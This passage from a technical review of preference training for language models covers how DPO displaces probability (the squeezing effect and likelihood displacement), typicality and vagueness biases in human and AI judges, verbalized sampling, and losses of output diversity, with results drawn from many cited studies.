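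Probabilities sum to one, so whatever probability the chosen and rejected responses together lose goes to other responses. The training loss has no term for those other responses. Researchers have found the lost probability going to text that was already likely under the model, to text that means the opposite of the chosen response, and sometimes to a token that had been among the least likely in the model's vocabulary.

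### Pushing down one option out of four

At each step, a language model gives every token a score z, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

Training lowers the log-probability of a rejected token r by following its gradient downhill. The derivative of log p_r is 1 − p_r with respect to the token's own logit and −p_i with respect to any other logit. A step of size η therefore makes these changes:

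rejected token: z_r → z_r − η(1 − p_r)

every other token: z_i → z_i + η p_i

All the other logits rise, each in proportion to its own probability. With four options and a step of size 1, the result is as follows.

| Option | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading option | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.708 |
| First bystander | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.208 |
| Second bystander | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.072 |
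| Rejected option | 0.05 | −0.95 | 0.013 |

The leading option gains 0.108 in probability, about two thirds of it from the bystanders, even though they were not rejected. Their logits rose, but by less than the leading option's, so their probabilities fell. The same happens with a very small step, where the log-probability of any option other than the rejected one changes by about η(p_i + p_r − Σ p_j²), which is positive here only for options with probability above 0.385.

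In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) prove that when a simple softmax classifier is trained to push down a rejected option, that option always loses probability and the most probable of the other options always gains. They call this the squeezing effect. How the remaining options change depends on the starting distribution. If all options start equally likely, the others gain equally, but if one option dominates, as is common in language models, everything else tends to fall.

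The effect is strongest when the rejected option was already unlikely. If training instead pushes down the leading option, its probability falls from 0.60 to 0.454, and the probabilities of the other three options rise to 0.362, 0.125 and 0.059.

DPO also pushes the chosen response up, which can cancel the effect. When the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, the two pushes raise one logit, lower the other and leave the rest unchanged. If the 0.10 option were the chosen one, it would rise to 0.238 and the leading option would fall to 0.526. But the two responses soon diverge, and after that their tokens follow different texts. Ren and Sutherland argue that squeezing dominates when those texts are dissimilar, though they leave the interaction between the two pushes to later work.

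### The squeezing effect in language models

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters with DPO, using 5,000 preference pairs at a time. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the likelihood of responses outside the pairs, including paraphrases, answers to other questions and random sentences. All of these became less likely, and so did the chosen responses, sometimes after an early rise.

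To find the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland recorded the model's top next token at every position in each chosen response. The total log-likelihood of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. This is good evidence of sharpening, but the top tokens don't form an answer that the model would write, because the model predicts each one from the words before it in the chosen response. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the sharper distributions make repeated phrases more common, which would make the text predictable but not necessarily generic.

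Other papers report similar changes. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) tracked several kinds of response to programming tasks and found that DPO made all of them less likely, while the top tokens became more likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses fell steadily during training.

If squeezing is worst when the rejected responses are unlikely, making them more likely beforehand should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland therefore gave a Qwen model supervised training on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO. Before DPO, this model won about 47% of comparisons with the standard one. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge and 60% with Claude 3 Haiku. Other responses also lost probability more slowly, as the theory predicts.

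### Likelihood displacement

Squeezing cannot explain every fall in the chosen response's probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train models on a single prompt whose chosen and rejected answers were one token each. Both tokens compete for the same position, so if training could adjust each logit separately, the chosen token's probability would have to rise. Instead, it fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 in every configuration. They use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen response's probability.

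| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Among the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo, 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma, 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3, 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The explanation lies in how a model computes its logits. It summarises the text so far in a list of numbers, the hidden vector h, and every token has a vector W of its own. The token's logit is the inner product of the two. Training moves h in the direction W_chosen − W_rejected, and this changes the logit of every token z in proportion to

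W_z · (W_chosen − W_rejected)

An invented two-dimensional example shows how training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can raise the probability of "Yes". Each word has two numbers, the first for how negative it is and the second for how mild it is. "No" is (3, 1), "Never" is (4, −1) and "Yes" is (−3, 1). The training direction is "No" minus "Never", which is (−1, 2), or less negative and milder. The inner products with this direction are −1 for "No", −6 for "Never" and +5 for "Yes". The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but "Yes" gains the most. The subtraction removes more of the chosen answer's meaning when the two answers have more in common.

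For longer responses, the hidden vectors matter too. Let a be the sum of the hidden vectors at each position of the chosen response, and b the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) as

CHES = a · b − a · a

A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that training can set hidden vectors directly, so Razin and colleagues tested its prediction by training three models on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, drawn from five levels of CHES. The chosen responses gained probability at low scores and lost it at high scores, and the loss always grew with the score. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

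In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response is often longer than the chosen one, because nearly all the inner products are positive and a longer response adds more of them. A short stock reply that is preferred to a long specific one may therefore be especially prone to displacement.

### Training to refuse, and refusing less

Razin and colleagues also tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a refusal counted as better than compliance. The models already refused most of the time, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. In those cases, a separate reward model picked the better one.

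DPO then lowered the refusal rates it was meant to raise. On the training prompts, Llama 3 8B Instruct's rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on new prompts fell by similar amounts. The models generated the pairs themselves, so avoiding unlikely rejected responses does not prevent this form of displacement.

Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised the refusal rates instead. DPO on a separate, human-labelled set of more distinct responses also avoided the problem. Razin and colleagues note that DPO usually improves general instruction-following, so much displacement is probably harmless, as when probability moves from one good answer to a paraphrase.

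### Why DPO's reference model doesn't stop it

The reference model affects the size of DPO's update on a pair but not its direction. DPO is derived from an objective whose KL penalty covers all possible responses, but its loss compares only the two in each pair.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the DPO loss follows from a goal whose penalty covers only the responses in the data, as well as from its usual one. If some unseen response earns at least as much reward as those in the data, every optimal solution to this second goal gives each response in the data at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference probability. Because both goals lead to the same loss, DPO allows displacement without requiring it. The paper's alternative, SquaredPO, regularises a response more strongly as its probability falls. In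 the paper's tests, it reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

*MaPPO* (2025) summarises earlier work that traces the fall in likelihood to the KL divergence. If responses come from the reference model, their average log-likelihood can only fall when the trained model moves away from it, because the average change is minus the KL divergence between the two models. This average covers chosen and rejected responses together, so the chosen ones could still gain if the rejected ones lost more.

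### Is the destination a generic answer?

Squeezing raises the probability of whatever is already likely under the model, so the 0.60 option in the example gains whether it begins a stock reply or the right answer. Safe replies tend to be the most likely ones when the model is uncertain, so squeezing is most likely to make answers generic in those cases. If the judge rejects a stock reply that is currently the most likely, that reply's probability falls and can spread among the alternatives, but if the judge rejects an unlikely specific reply, the most likely reply gains probability.

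The refusal experiment clearly shows that displaced probability does not always go to generic text. Training moved probability from stock refusals, which fit thousands of unsafe prompts, to compliant answers, which have to address the particular request. In the one-token experiments, the non-committal "Maybe" gained probability in one case, but so did the much less cautious "No" and "Never".

The lost probability can even go to text that was very unlikely under the original model. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained Llama 2 7B to rank responses about driving by their length-normalised likelihood, without a reference model. The trained model ranked the best response first in 99.5% of unseen lists, but when generating text, it almost always repeated the meaningless token "textt". Fourteen of the 17 model lineages they tested collapsed in a similar way, some cycling through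 forms of one ordinary word. Before training, the tokens that took over were typically 17 to 39 nats below the model's most likely tokens.

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues traced the collapse to a shift in the hidden vectors that was nearly the same for every prompt and for both chosen and rejected responses. In four collapsed models, this shift lowered the log-probability of both responses by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the gap between them by less than 3, so the loss did little to correct it. Adding the shift to an untrained copy of the model reproduced the collapse, while random shifts of the same size did not.

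A model that gives every prompt the same output has a PMI of zero, so it is as uninformative as the blandest stock reply. Here, though, the repeated output was not text that was already popular. Standard DPO did not collapse in these experiments, but adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not prevent collapse. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues attribute DPO's stability to the fact that it stops pushing while the per-token gap is still small. SimPO collapsed on two Llama models when training started from the base versions and ran three times as long as usual.

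### Holding up the chosen response

The most direct remedy is to add a supervised term on the chosen response, as CPO and ORPO do. In the refusal experiment, this term prevented the drop in refusals, although filtering the pairs by CHES raised refusal rates further. The term did not prevent the collapse in *ECHO*. It raises the probability of stock phrases along with everything else in the chosen responses, so it protects against displacement without making answers more specific.

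*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) uses no reference model and combines three loss terms. The first is a supervised term. The second penalises the model when tokens in the rejected response become too improbable, with a threshold at a probability of about 0.29. The third widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses until the length-normalised lead reaches 1.5 nats. Afanasyev and Iov trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and scored them on MT-Bench, where an AI judge rates answers out of 10.

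| Training | Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen3, 4B | Gemma 3, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 4.56 | 5.40 | 4.71 |
| DPO | 4.92 | 5.30 | 5.15 |
| SimPO | 4.22 | 5.72 | 5.03 |
| SLIME | 5.49 | 5.93 | 6.15 |

Removing the supervised term cut Gemma's score from 6.15 to 5.21, more than removing any other part. On Arena-Hard, a harder test, SLIME beat DPO on two of the three models. Afanasyev and Iov attribute SimPO's weak results to the model unlearning good responses, but they report only benchmark scores, so likelihood displacement is still a guess at the cause. Each method also used the same settings on all three models, which may have put SimPO at a disadvantage.

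### Easing off the rejected response

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, weaken the push on a rejected response once it is already unlikely. They multiply its term in the DPO loss by a gate between 0 and 1:

g = σ(50 × (s − 0.10))

Here s is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. A rejected response with a length-normalised log-likelihood of −1.5 has s = 0.22 and a gate of nearly 1, so training proceeds as usual. At a log-likelihood of −3, s is 0.05 and the gate is about 0.08. A second version uses a low percentile of the token probabilities instead of the mean, to catch responses with a few very unlikely tokens.

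The table shows changes in log-likelihood for Pythia 410M, compared with the model before preference training. Cal-DPO ties the scores to fixed targets, much as IPO does with the gap between them.

| Training | Gap between chosen and rejected | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO after supervised training on both responses | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
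| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO, mean version | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

The gate stopped the chosen responses from losing probability and nearly eliminated the damage to unrelated ones, but it also made the gap smaller. IPO reached the same gap with far less damage than DPO, so much of the harm seems to come from pushing further than necessary. Ren and Sutherland's remedy, in the second row, did not help the chosen responses here.

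The problem varies greatly between models. On the same dialogue data, DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses by 6.24 nats in Qwen1.5 7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA 7B, so there was little for the gate to fix in LLaMA. AI judges preferred the gated models' answers in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but the comparisons covered only 30 prompts.

### Keeping the pair's total probability

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the responses missing from the data. In its example, a model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and training uses one pair in which B beats A. If the unnormalised scores of A and B fall to 0.10 and 0.15, while C, which never appears in training, stays at 0.30, the sum of the scores (the partition function) shrinks from 1 to 0.55. Dividing by it gives probabilities of 0.18, 0.27 and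 0.55. B is now more likely than A, but only C has gained probability, without any evidence in its favour.

The example shows that unseen responses must gain probability, but not which ones. If thousands of unseen responses took the place of C, the squeezing effect and the model's hidden vectors would determine how much probability each one gained.

Im and colleagues add a penalty that discourages changes in the pair's total probability:

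λ × ( log [ (p̄(chosen) + p̄(rejected)) / (p̄_ref(chosen) + p̄_ref(rejected)) ] )²

Here p̄ is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. The preferred response can then gain probability only from the rejected one, at least approximately. The resulting methods are called N-DPO and N-SimPO. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 7B |
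|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% | 21.7% | 9.0% |
| DPO with a supervised term | 20.1% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| N-DPO | 25.5% | 25.0% | 9.9% |
| SimPO | 26.3% | 26.7% | 5.2% |
| N-SimPO | 26.1% | 25.5% | 8.7% |

N-DPO improved on DPO for all three models and also did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. N-SimPO's results were mixed, with a clear gain only on OLMo, where its knowledge and reasoning scores fell by almost 5 points on average. The supervised term did badly here, especially on Llama, but it was useful in SLIME, which suggests that its effect depends heavily on the rest of the loss.

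Im and colleagues also examined which tokens accounted for displacement in Llama. DPO changed most token log-probabilities by less than 2.5 nats, but the token that fell most in a response typically lost about 10 nats. A few tokens can therefore cause a large fall in a response's likelihood, which may be why DPO often improves a model's answers even as the chosen responses become less likely.

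## Do human and AI judges prefer typical text?

Preference labels can also pull a model towards likely responses, because the model will learn a judge's taste for familiar wording whichever loss is used. There is fairly good evidence that judges' choices correlate with likelihood, especially for AI judges. The evidence that judges prefer generic answers is much weaker, because people also reward detail.

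### A reward that includes likelihood

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the preference for familiar text typicality bias. They base the idea on psychology, where experiments have found that people come to like things they have met before and take easily processed text to be truer and better. Their model splits the reward behind a judge's choices into two parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x)

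Here r_true is the response's real quality and α is the weight of typicality. The likelihood under a base model, one trained only to predict text, measures how typical the response is. The full model also has a noise term, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a judge compares two responses.

If α is positive, the optimum of the KL-regularised objective raises the reference distribution to the power 1 + α/β, just as a likelihood reward does. An unusual response can still win if it is clearly better. Typicality decides the outcome when responses are equally good, which Zhang and colleagues expect to be common in tasks such as writing jokes. They argue that even a perfect reward model and a perfect optimiser would reproduce the bias.

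### Estimating the bias

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. A logistic regression then predicted which response had the higher helpfulness rating from the difference in length-normalised likelihood. They ran it with likelihoods from two base models, and again on all 28,283 pairs with correctness as a second predictor. *Verbalized Sampling* reports these results:

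| Base model | Pairs | Estimate of α | Standard error | Odds of winning, per standard deviation of typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Equal correctness | 0.57 | 0.07 | 1.42 times |
| GLM 4.5 | Equal correctness | 0.65 | 0.07 | 1.47 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B | All, adjusted for correctness | 0.46 | 0.05 | 1.80 times |
| GLM 4.5 | All, adjusted for correctness | 0.49 | 0.05 | 1.83 times |

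In the matched pairs, a response one standard deviation more typical than the other won about 59% of the time, which is a real but modest effect.

A second check used five smaller base models and 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. This is weak evidence of bias because the check did not control for quality. A model trained on human writing should give good answers somewhat higher probability than bad ones.

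The estimates also use a different unit from the theory, because the regression used the average log-likelihood per token, while the reward formula contains the log-likelihood of the whole response. In the tenant's deposit example, the generic reply leads by 0.3 nats per token, so an α of 0.57 gives it an extra reward of 0.17, and judges who saw no difference in quality would choose it 54% of the time. Over the whole response it leads by 18 nats, so the same α would give it an extra reward of about 10, and those judges would choose the specific reply once in roughly 29,000 comparisons, far less often than real judges would.

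The difference affects how much sharpening to expect. With β = 0.1, inserting 0.57 directly into the power formula gives a power of 6.7, which would be drastic. But 0.57 is a per-token estimate, and for responses of 200 tokens it corresponds to a power of only about 1.03. HelpSteer therefore supports the direction of the effect that Zhang and colleagues derive, but not a collapse as large as a power of 6.7 would produce.

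### What the estimate might confuse with typicality

Two equally correct responses can still differ in quality. One may be clearer, better organised or more complete, and a base model may well give that one the higher likelihood. The regression would then count part of this difference in quality as typicality bias.

Length may also be a confounder, because the regressions do not adjust for it. Later tokens are often easier to predict because they have more text before them, so long answers can have a higher average likelihood per token. If the raters found longer answers more helpful, α would partly reflect that preference.

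For generic responses, the main problem is that likelihood combines relevance and popularity. An answer about the wrong subject is improbable given the question, and raters will rightly call it unhelpful, so a positive α could come entirely from raters who reward relevance. Separating the two would take a regression with PMI (relevance) and the response prior (popularity) as separate predictors, which Zhang and colleagues did not run.

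### AI judges and familiar text

Developers often use language models as judges because they are cheaper than people. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) examines why some of these judges favour their own answers, using Chatbot Arena conversations in which people had already voted for the answer they preferred. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer.

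Wataoka and colleagues suspected that the judges were responding to familiarity. For six open models, they computed the perplexity of both responses under the judge, grouped the pairs by the difference, and compared the judge's choices in each group with people's. Four of the six favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did, as did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models tested later. For most judges, this held whether or not the judge had written the response, so the cause seems to be familiarity rather than authorship.

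The human votes make this comparison more convincing than the HelpSteer regression, because if low-perplexity responses were simply better, people should have favoured them as strongly as the model judges did. But most of these judges were weak models from 2023, and a judge that cannot assess an answer may judge it by its fluency instead. Wataoka and colleagues also couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the model with the largest self-preference, so their explanation is untested for that model.

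Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, examined newer models with better controls. Judges from four model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) made 9,312 judgments comparing answers to 194 prompts, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. No judge assessed its own output. An answer still received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of its own family than from judges of other families.

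Answers from the judge's own family were also more predictable to it, with an average log-likelihood of −0.69 per token, compared with −1.38 for other families. When Awuni and colleagues added this likelihood advantage to a regression that already controlled for length, style and estimated quality, the effect of family shrank by 61%. The odds of support were about 15% higher for each standard deviation of likelihood advantage. Awuni and colleagues describe the result as an association, and they did not test whether changing a text's likelihood changed the verdict.

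Answer order was a much bigger problem for the judges than likelihood. In 55.4% of pairs, the judge picked a different winner when the two answers swapped places.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used exam questions with professionally translated answers to test whether low perplexity explains why AI judges often favour English answers. For M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual judge, the correlation between perplexity and preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was still more inclined to choose an English answer when the other answer was in Chinese. Zhou and colleagues conclude that perplexity can't fully explain the language bias. Exam answers are very different from open-ended advice, so the correlation may not be the same size there.

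All three experiments used likelihood under the judge model itself. This likelihood affects training most directly when the judge and the trained model assign high probability to the same text, as two models from one family probably do. A judge from another family might reward text that is unlikely under the trained model.

### Vague answers and detailed ones

An answer can have low perplexity without being generic. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested vagueness, which is closer to genericness. GPT-4o rewrote answers to be vaguer, touching on many aspects of a topic without detail, and then rewrote the vague versions to be concrete at about the same length. Four reward models and three AI judges chose between the two versions.

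The reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time, much more often than the human raters did, and they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. The AI judges also favoured vague answers more than people did. The correlation between vagueness and people's choices was about the same in the reward models' training data as in the experiment, so much of the reward models' preference for vagueness seems to have arisen during training rather than from the labels.

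This is the best evidence here that judges favour uninformative text, but it has weaknesses. The questions were all about research on language processing, and the human raters had co-written the paper and knew what they hoped to find. In the example Bharadwaj and colleagues give, the vague answer is also laid out as a series of labelled points. The reward models chose structured text in 89.5% of a separate set of comparisons, so some of the apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for lists. The bias is also fairly easy to reduce. Further training on pairs in which the vague answer was marked as worse cut the preference for vagueness by about 30 percentage points and barely changed scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models.

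People mostly seem to prefer less typical text. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fitted a simple linear model to two preference datasets, using features such as "provides minimal detail and context". In SHP, which comes from Reddit, that feature had a negative coefficient (−0.172), while being longer and more detailed had a positive one (+0.170). The largest coefficient was for conveying surprise or unexpectedness (+0.217). This is hard to reconcile with a general preference for typical text, although a response can express surprise in very ordinary words. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, educational content had the largest positive coefficient.

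*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise found a consistent but modest length-related bias in human preferences. Refusals hardly distinguished chosen from rejected responses in that study, so its raters had no strong preference for caution. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues had answers padded without adding content, people preferred the longer version only 33.7% of the time, while reward models preferred it 60.1% of the time.

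Preferences also depend on who is judging. Movva and colleagues found in *What's in My Human Feedback?* that Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while annotators of the HH-RLHF and PRISM datasets disliked them. Users of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) tended to vote against refusals. Using a single α for all human judges is therefore a considerable simplification.

Judges can prefer both typical text and detail. A long answer in the usual style of an AI assistant, with headings and standard advice, may be easy to predict and still contain plenty that is specific to the question. Training on labels that reward both properties would push a model towards a familiar style more than towards "it depends". The tenant would get a list of advice about deposits, the same one given to everyone else who asks about a deposit.

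### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues also propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that needs no training. Instead of "Tell me a joke about coffee", the prompt asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. The researchers reason that a collapsed model gives the most likely response to any prompt, which is one particular joke for the first prompt and a list of different jokes for the second. With probabilities attached, the list can approximate the base model's distribution, and a program can then draw a joke from the list according to those probabilities.

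This works only if a model can describe a distribution that it can't sample from, and there is separate evidence for that. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* found gaps of more than 14 nats between options that should have been equally likely. Raising the sampling temperature to 2 would halve a 14-nat gap, but one option would still be about 1,100 times as probable as the other.

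The main tests used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, with 30 responses per prompt. Diversity is 100% minus the average similarity of the responses' embeddings, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored quality. The figures are averages over the models tested.

| Task and measure | One response per request | Five per request | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, diversity | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
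| Poems, quality | 61.9 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| Stories, diversity | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Stories, quality | 59.3 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Jokes, diversity | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| Jokes, quality | 84.0 | 82.8 | 82.8 |

Verbalized sampling made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as ordinary prompting. Most of the gain came from asking for five responses at once, 59% for stories and 89% for jokes. When humans rated the stories, however, nearly all the gain came from adding probabilities to the list. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated diversity at 2.74 for ordinary prompting, 2.76 for plain lists and 3.06 for lists with probabilities. For jokes, nearly all the gain in human ratings came from the plain list.

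Verbalized sampling also helped outside creative writing. When models played people being asked to donate to a charity, it raised distinct-2 from 0.633 to 0.763, close to the 0.809 of real participants, and replaced some stock pleasantries with more substantial replies. It also produced more useful math practice problems. Small models trained on these problems averaged 36.1% on three tests, compared with 34.3% for problems from plain lists and 30.6% for problems requested one at a time.

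The method has drawbacks. Generating five responses takes more time and computation than generating one, and quality drops if the list gets too long. Weaker models sometimes handle the more complicated request badly, and the effect on quality varies even among strong models. Quality scores for GPT-4.1's poems fell from 68.6 to 63.7, while those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's poems rose from 60.6 to 69.7. A list of responses also can't replace independent samples in some applications, such as surveys that simulate each respondent separately.

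A later comparison was less favourable to verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models simple questions with many possible answers and measured how many of them the models gave. With up to 100 answers allowed, the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 89.3% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 77.6% for GPT-4o, while asking for all the answers covered 92.4% and 92.8%. Some of that difference came from where the instructions were placed. When both kinds of instruction were in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), verbalized sampling was ahead by 6 points on Llama and 1 point on GPT-4o.

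Verbalized sampling should help regardless of what made one response dominant, so its success does not show that typicality bias caused the collapse. Zhang and colleagues' test of the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model family, suggests that much of the collapse had another cause. With ordinary prompting, the diversity of the model's poems fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised training on example answers, then to 10.8% after DPO. Biased preference labels could explain only the second fall, since the first happened before the model was trained on any.

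## Does preference training make answers less varied or less informative?

There is good evidence that post-trained models repeat themselves more than base models when given the same request again, although some measures show no loss of variety. Preference training causes some of this repetition, but supervised training often causes more. Hardly anyone has measured whether the answers also become less informative.

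### Summaries of Reddit posts

Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts and compared supervised training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model and a KL penalty.

Summaries of the same post were much less varied after RLHF than after supervised training alone, in both wording and meaning. Across different posts, the supervised model's summaries were only slightly more varied. The diversity measure based on contradictions showed no meaningful difference in either case. A stronger KL penalty lowered both the quality of the summaries and the variety among summaries of the same post.

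Kirk and colleagues also ran initial tests on models that follow general instructions and found no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspect this is because their metrics suit outputs of about a sentence, while instruction-following answers are longer, especially after RLHF. This null result gets less attention than the summarization results, although general instructions are closer to how people use chatbots.

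The two kinds of diversity have different implications for generic answers. If entropy is the measure of variety, they are related to PMI by an exact formula:

average PMI = entropy of responses across all prompts − average entropy of responses to one prompt

Suppose users send 100 different prompts equally often. The table compares three invented models, with entropies in nats.

| How the model replies | Entropy within a prompt | Entropy across prompts | Average PMI |
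|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one of 10 replies written for that prompt | 2.3 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| Always gives the same reply, written for that prompt | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Picks one of 10 stock replies, whatever the prompt | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |

The model with a single reply per prompt has no variety within a prompt, but it is just as informative as the model with ten replies per prompt. The model with stock replies is completely generic, yet its replies to any one prompt look varied. A model that gives replies that fit any prompt will therefore have low variety across prompts, but low variety across prompts can also have other causes.

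Kirk and colleagues' diversity scores fell a lot within prompts and only a little across them. If the scores behaved like entropies, this would mean that RLHF raised average PMI. The evidence is only suggestive, because the scores count word sequences and compare embeddings. Still, a general shift to boilerplate should have reduced diversity more across prompts than within them. Kirk and colleagues interpret the small fall across prompts as a drift towards one style of writing whatever the input, which could happen without any loss of content.

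### "Are bugs real?"

The suspicion that RLHF makes answers less varied comes in large part from *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 blog post by the pseudonymous writer janus. The post describes OpenAI's text-davinci-002. When asked "are bugs real?", the model repeatedly replied that there is no one answer, often assigning individual tokens a probability above 99%. It gave almost the same reply to "Are AIs real?".

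The author then tried to change the model's conclusion by editing the reply partway through. One edit inserted a sentence about people who naively mistake shadows for substance. The model worked the sentence into its reply but still ended with the same wording, which left the question of whether bugs are real up to the individual. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text quickly became incoherent.

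This reply is generic, predictable, cautious and unvaried, so it illustrates the complaint about chatbots unusually well. The post's original title named RLHF as the cause. Its author later added a correction saying that several credible sources had reported that OpenAI did not use RLHF to train text-davinci-002. OpenAI had described its method as "similar but slightly different" and said that it used the same human feedback data. The example therefore can't count as evidence about RLHF, although it doesn't rule out preference data as a cause.

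The author had discussed the model's behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and none of them had questioned the attribution. Anyone who compares a finished chatbot with a base model can make the same mistake, because the chatbot has gone through several further stages of training.

### Olmo 3, one stage at a time

Karouzos and colleagues avoided much of this problem by testing Olmo 3 after each stage of its training. They took 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model and drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, from summaries to stories.

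The Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its supervised training used about 2.3 million examples written by two teacher models. The Instruct version started from Think's supervised checkpoint and then trained on answers from a wider range of sources. RL-Zero skipped supervised training and DPO. The table shows how much each stage changed the variety of meaning, as a percentage of the base model's variety, using sentence embeddings to measure it.

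| Version | Supervised training | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

DPO accounts for about a third of the loss of variety in Instruct and for very little in Think. But Think had already lost most of its variety when DPO began, so there was less to remove. The preference pairs also differed somewhat between the two versions. These results therefore can't show how much variety DPO removes in general. RL-Zero kept its variety but remained a much weaker model. It solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

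On creative writing prompts, Think's stories were much the same in meaning but differed in wording. The score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while the average distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A test that counted only word sequences, as many older ones did, would have shown a gain in diversity. Despite the loss of variety in meaning, judges preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

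Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct outputs alone. On IFEval, 83% of the fall in diversity remained, so most of the lost variety there was among correct outputs. On the mathematics tasks 57% to 64% remained, and on HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10%. When a question has a right answer, diversity may fall largely because the model makes fewer mistakes.

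When a model's answers are less varied, sampling several of them helps less, even if the answers are good. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, partly because Think was already right so often and partly because its 16 answers were nearly identical.

*Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates the variety of next-token predictions from the variety of whole outputs, and finds that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds that as reinforcement learning concentrated a model's answers to questions it had solved, the model also gave fewer different answers to questions it had not solved. That training rewarded correct answers rather than human preferences, but it shows that a change learned on some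 prompts can affect others.

### Random numbers, games and poems

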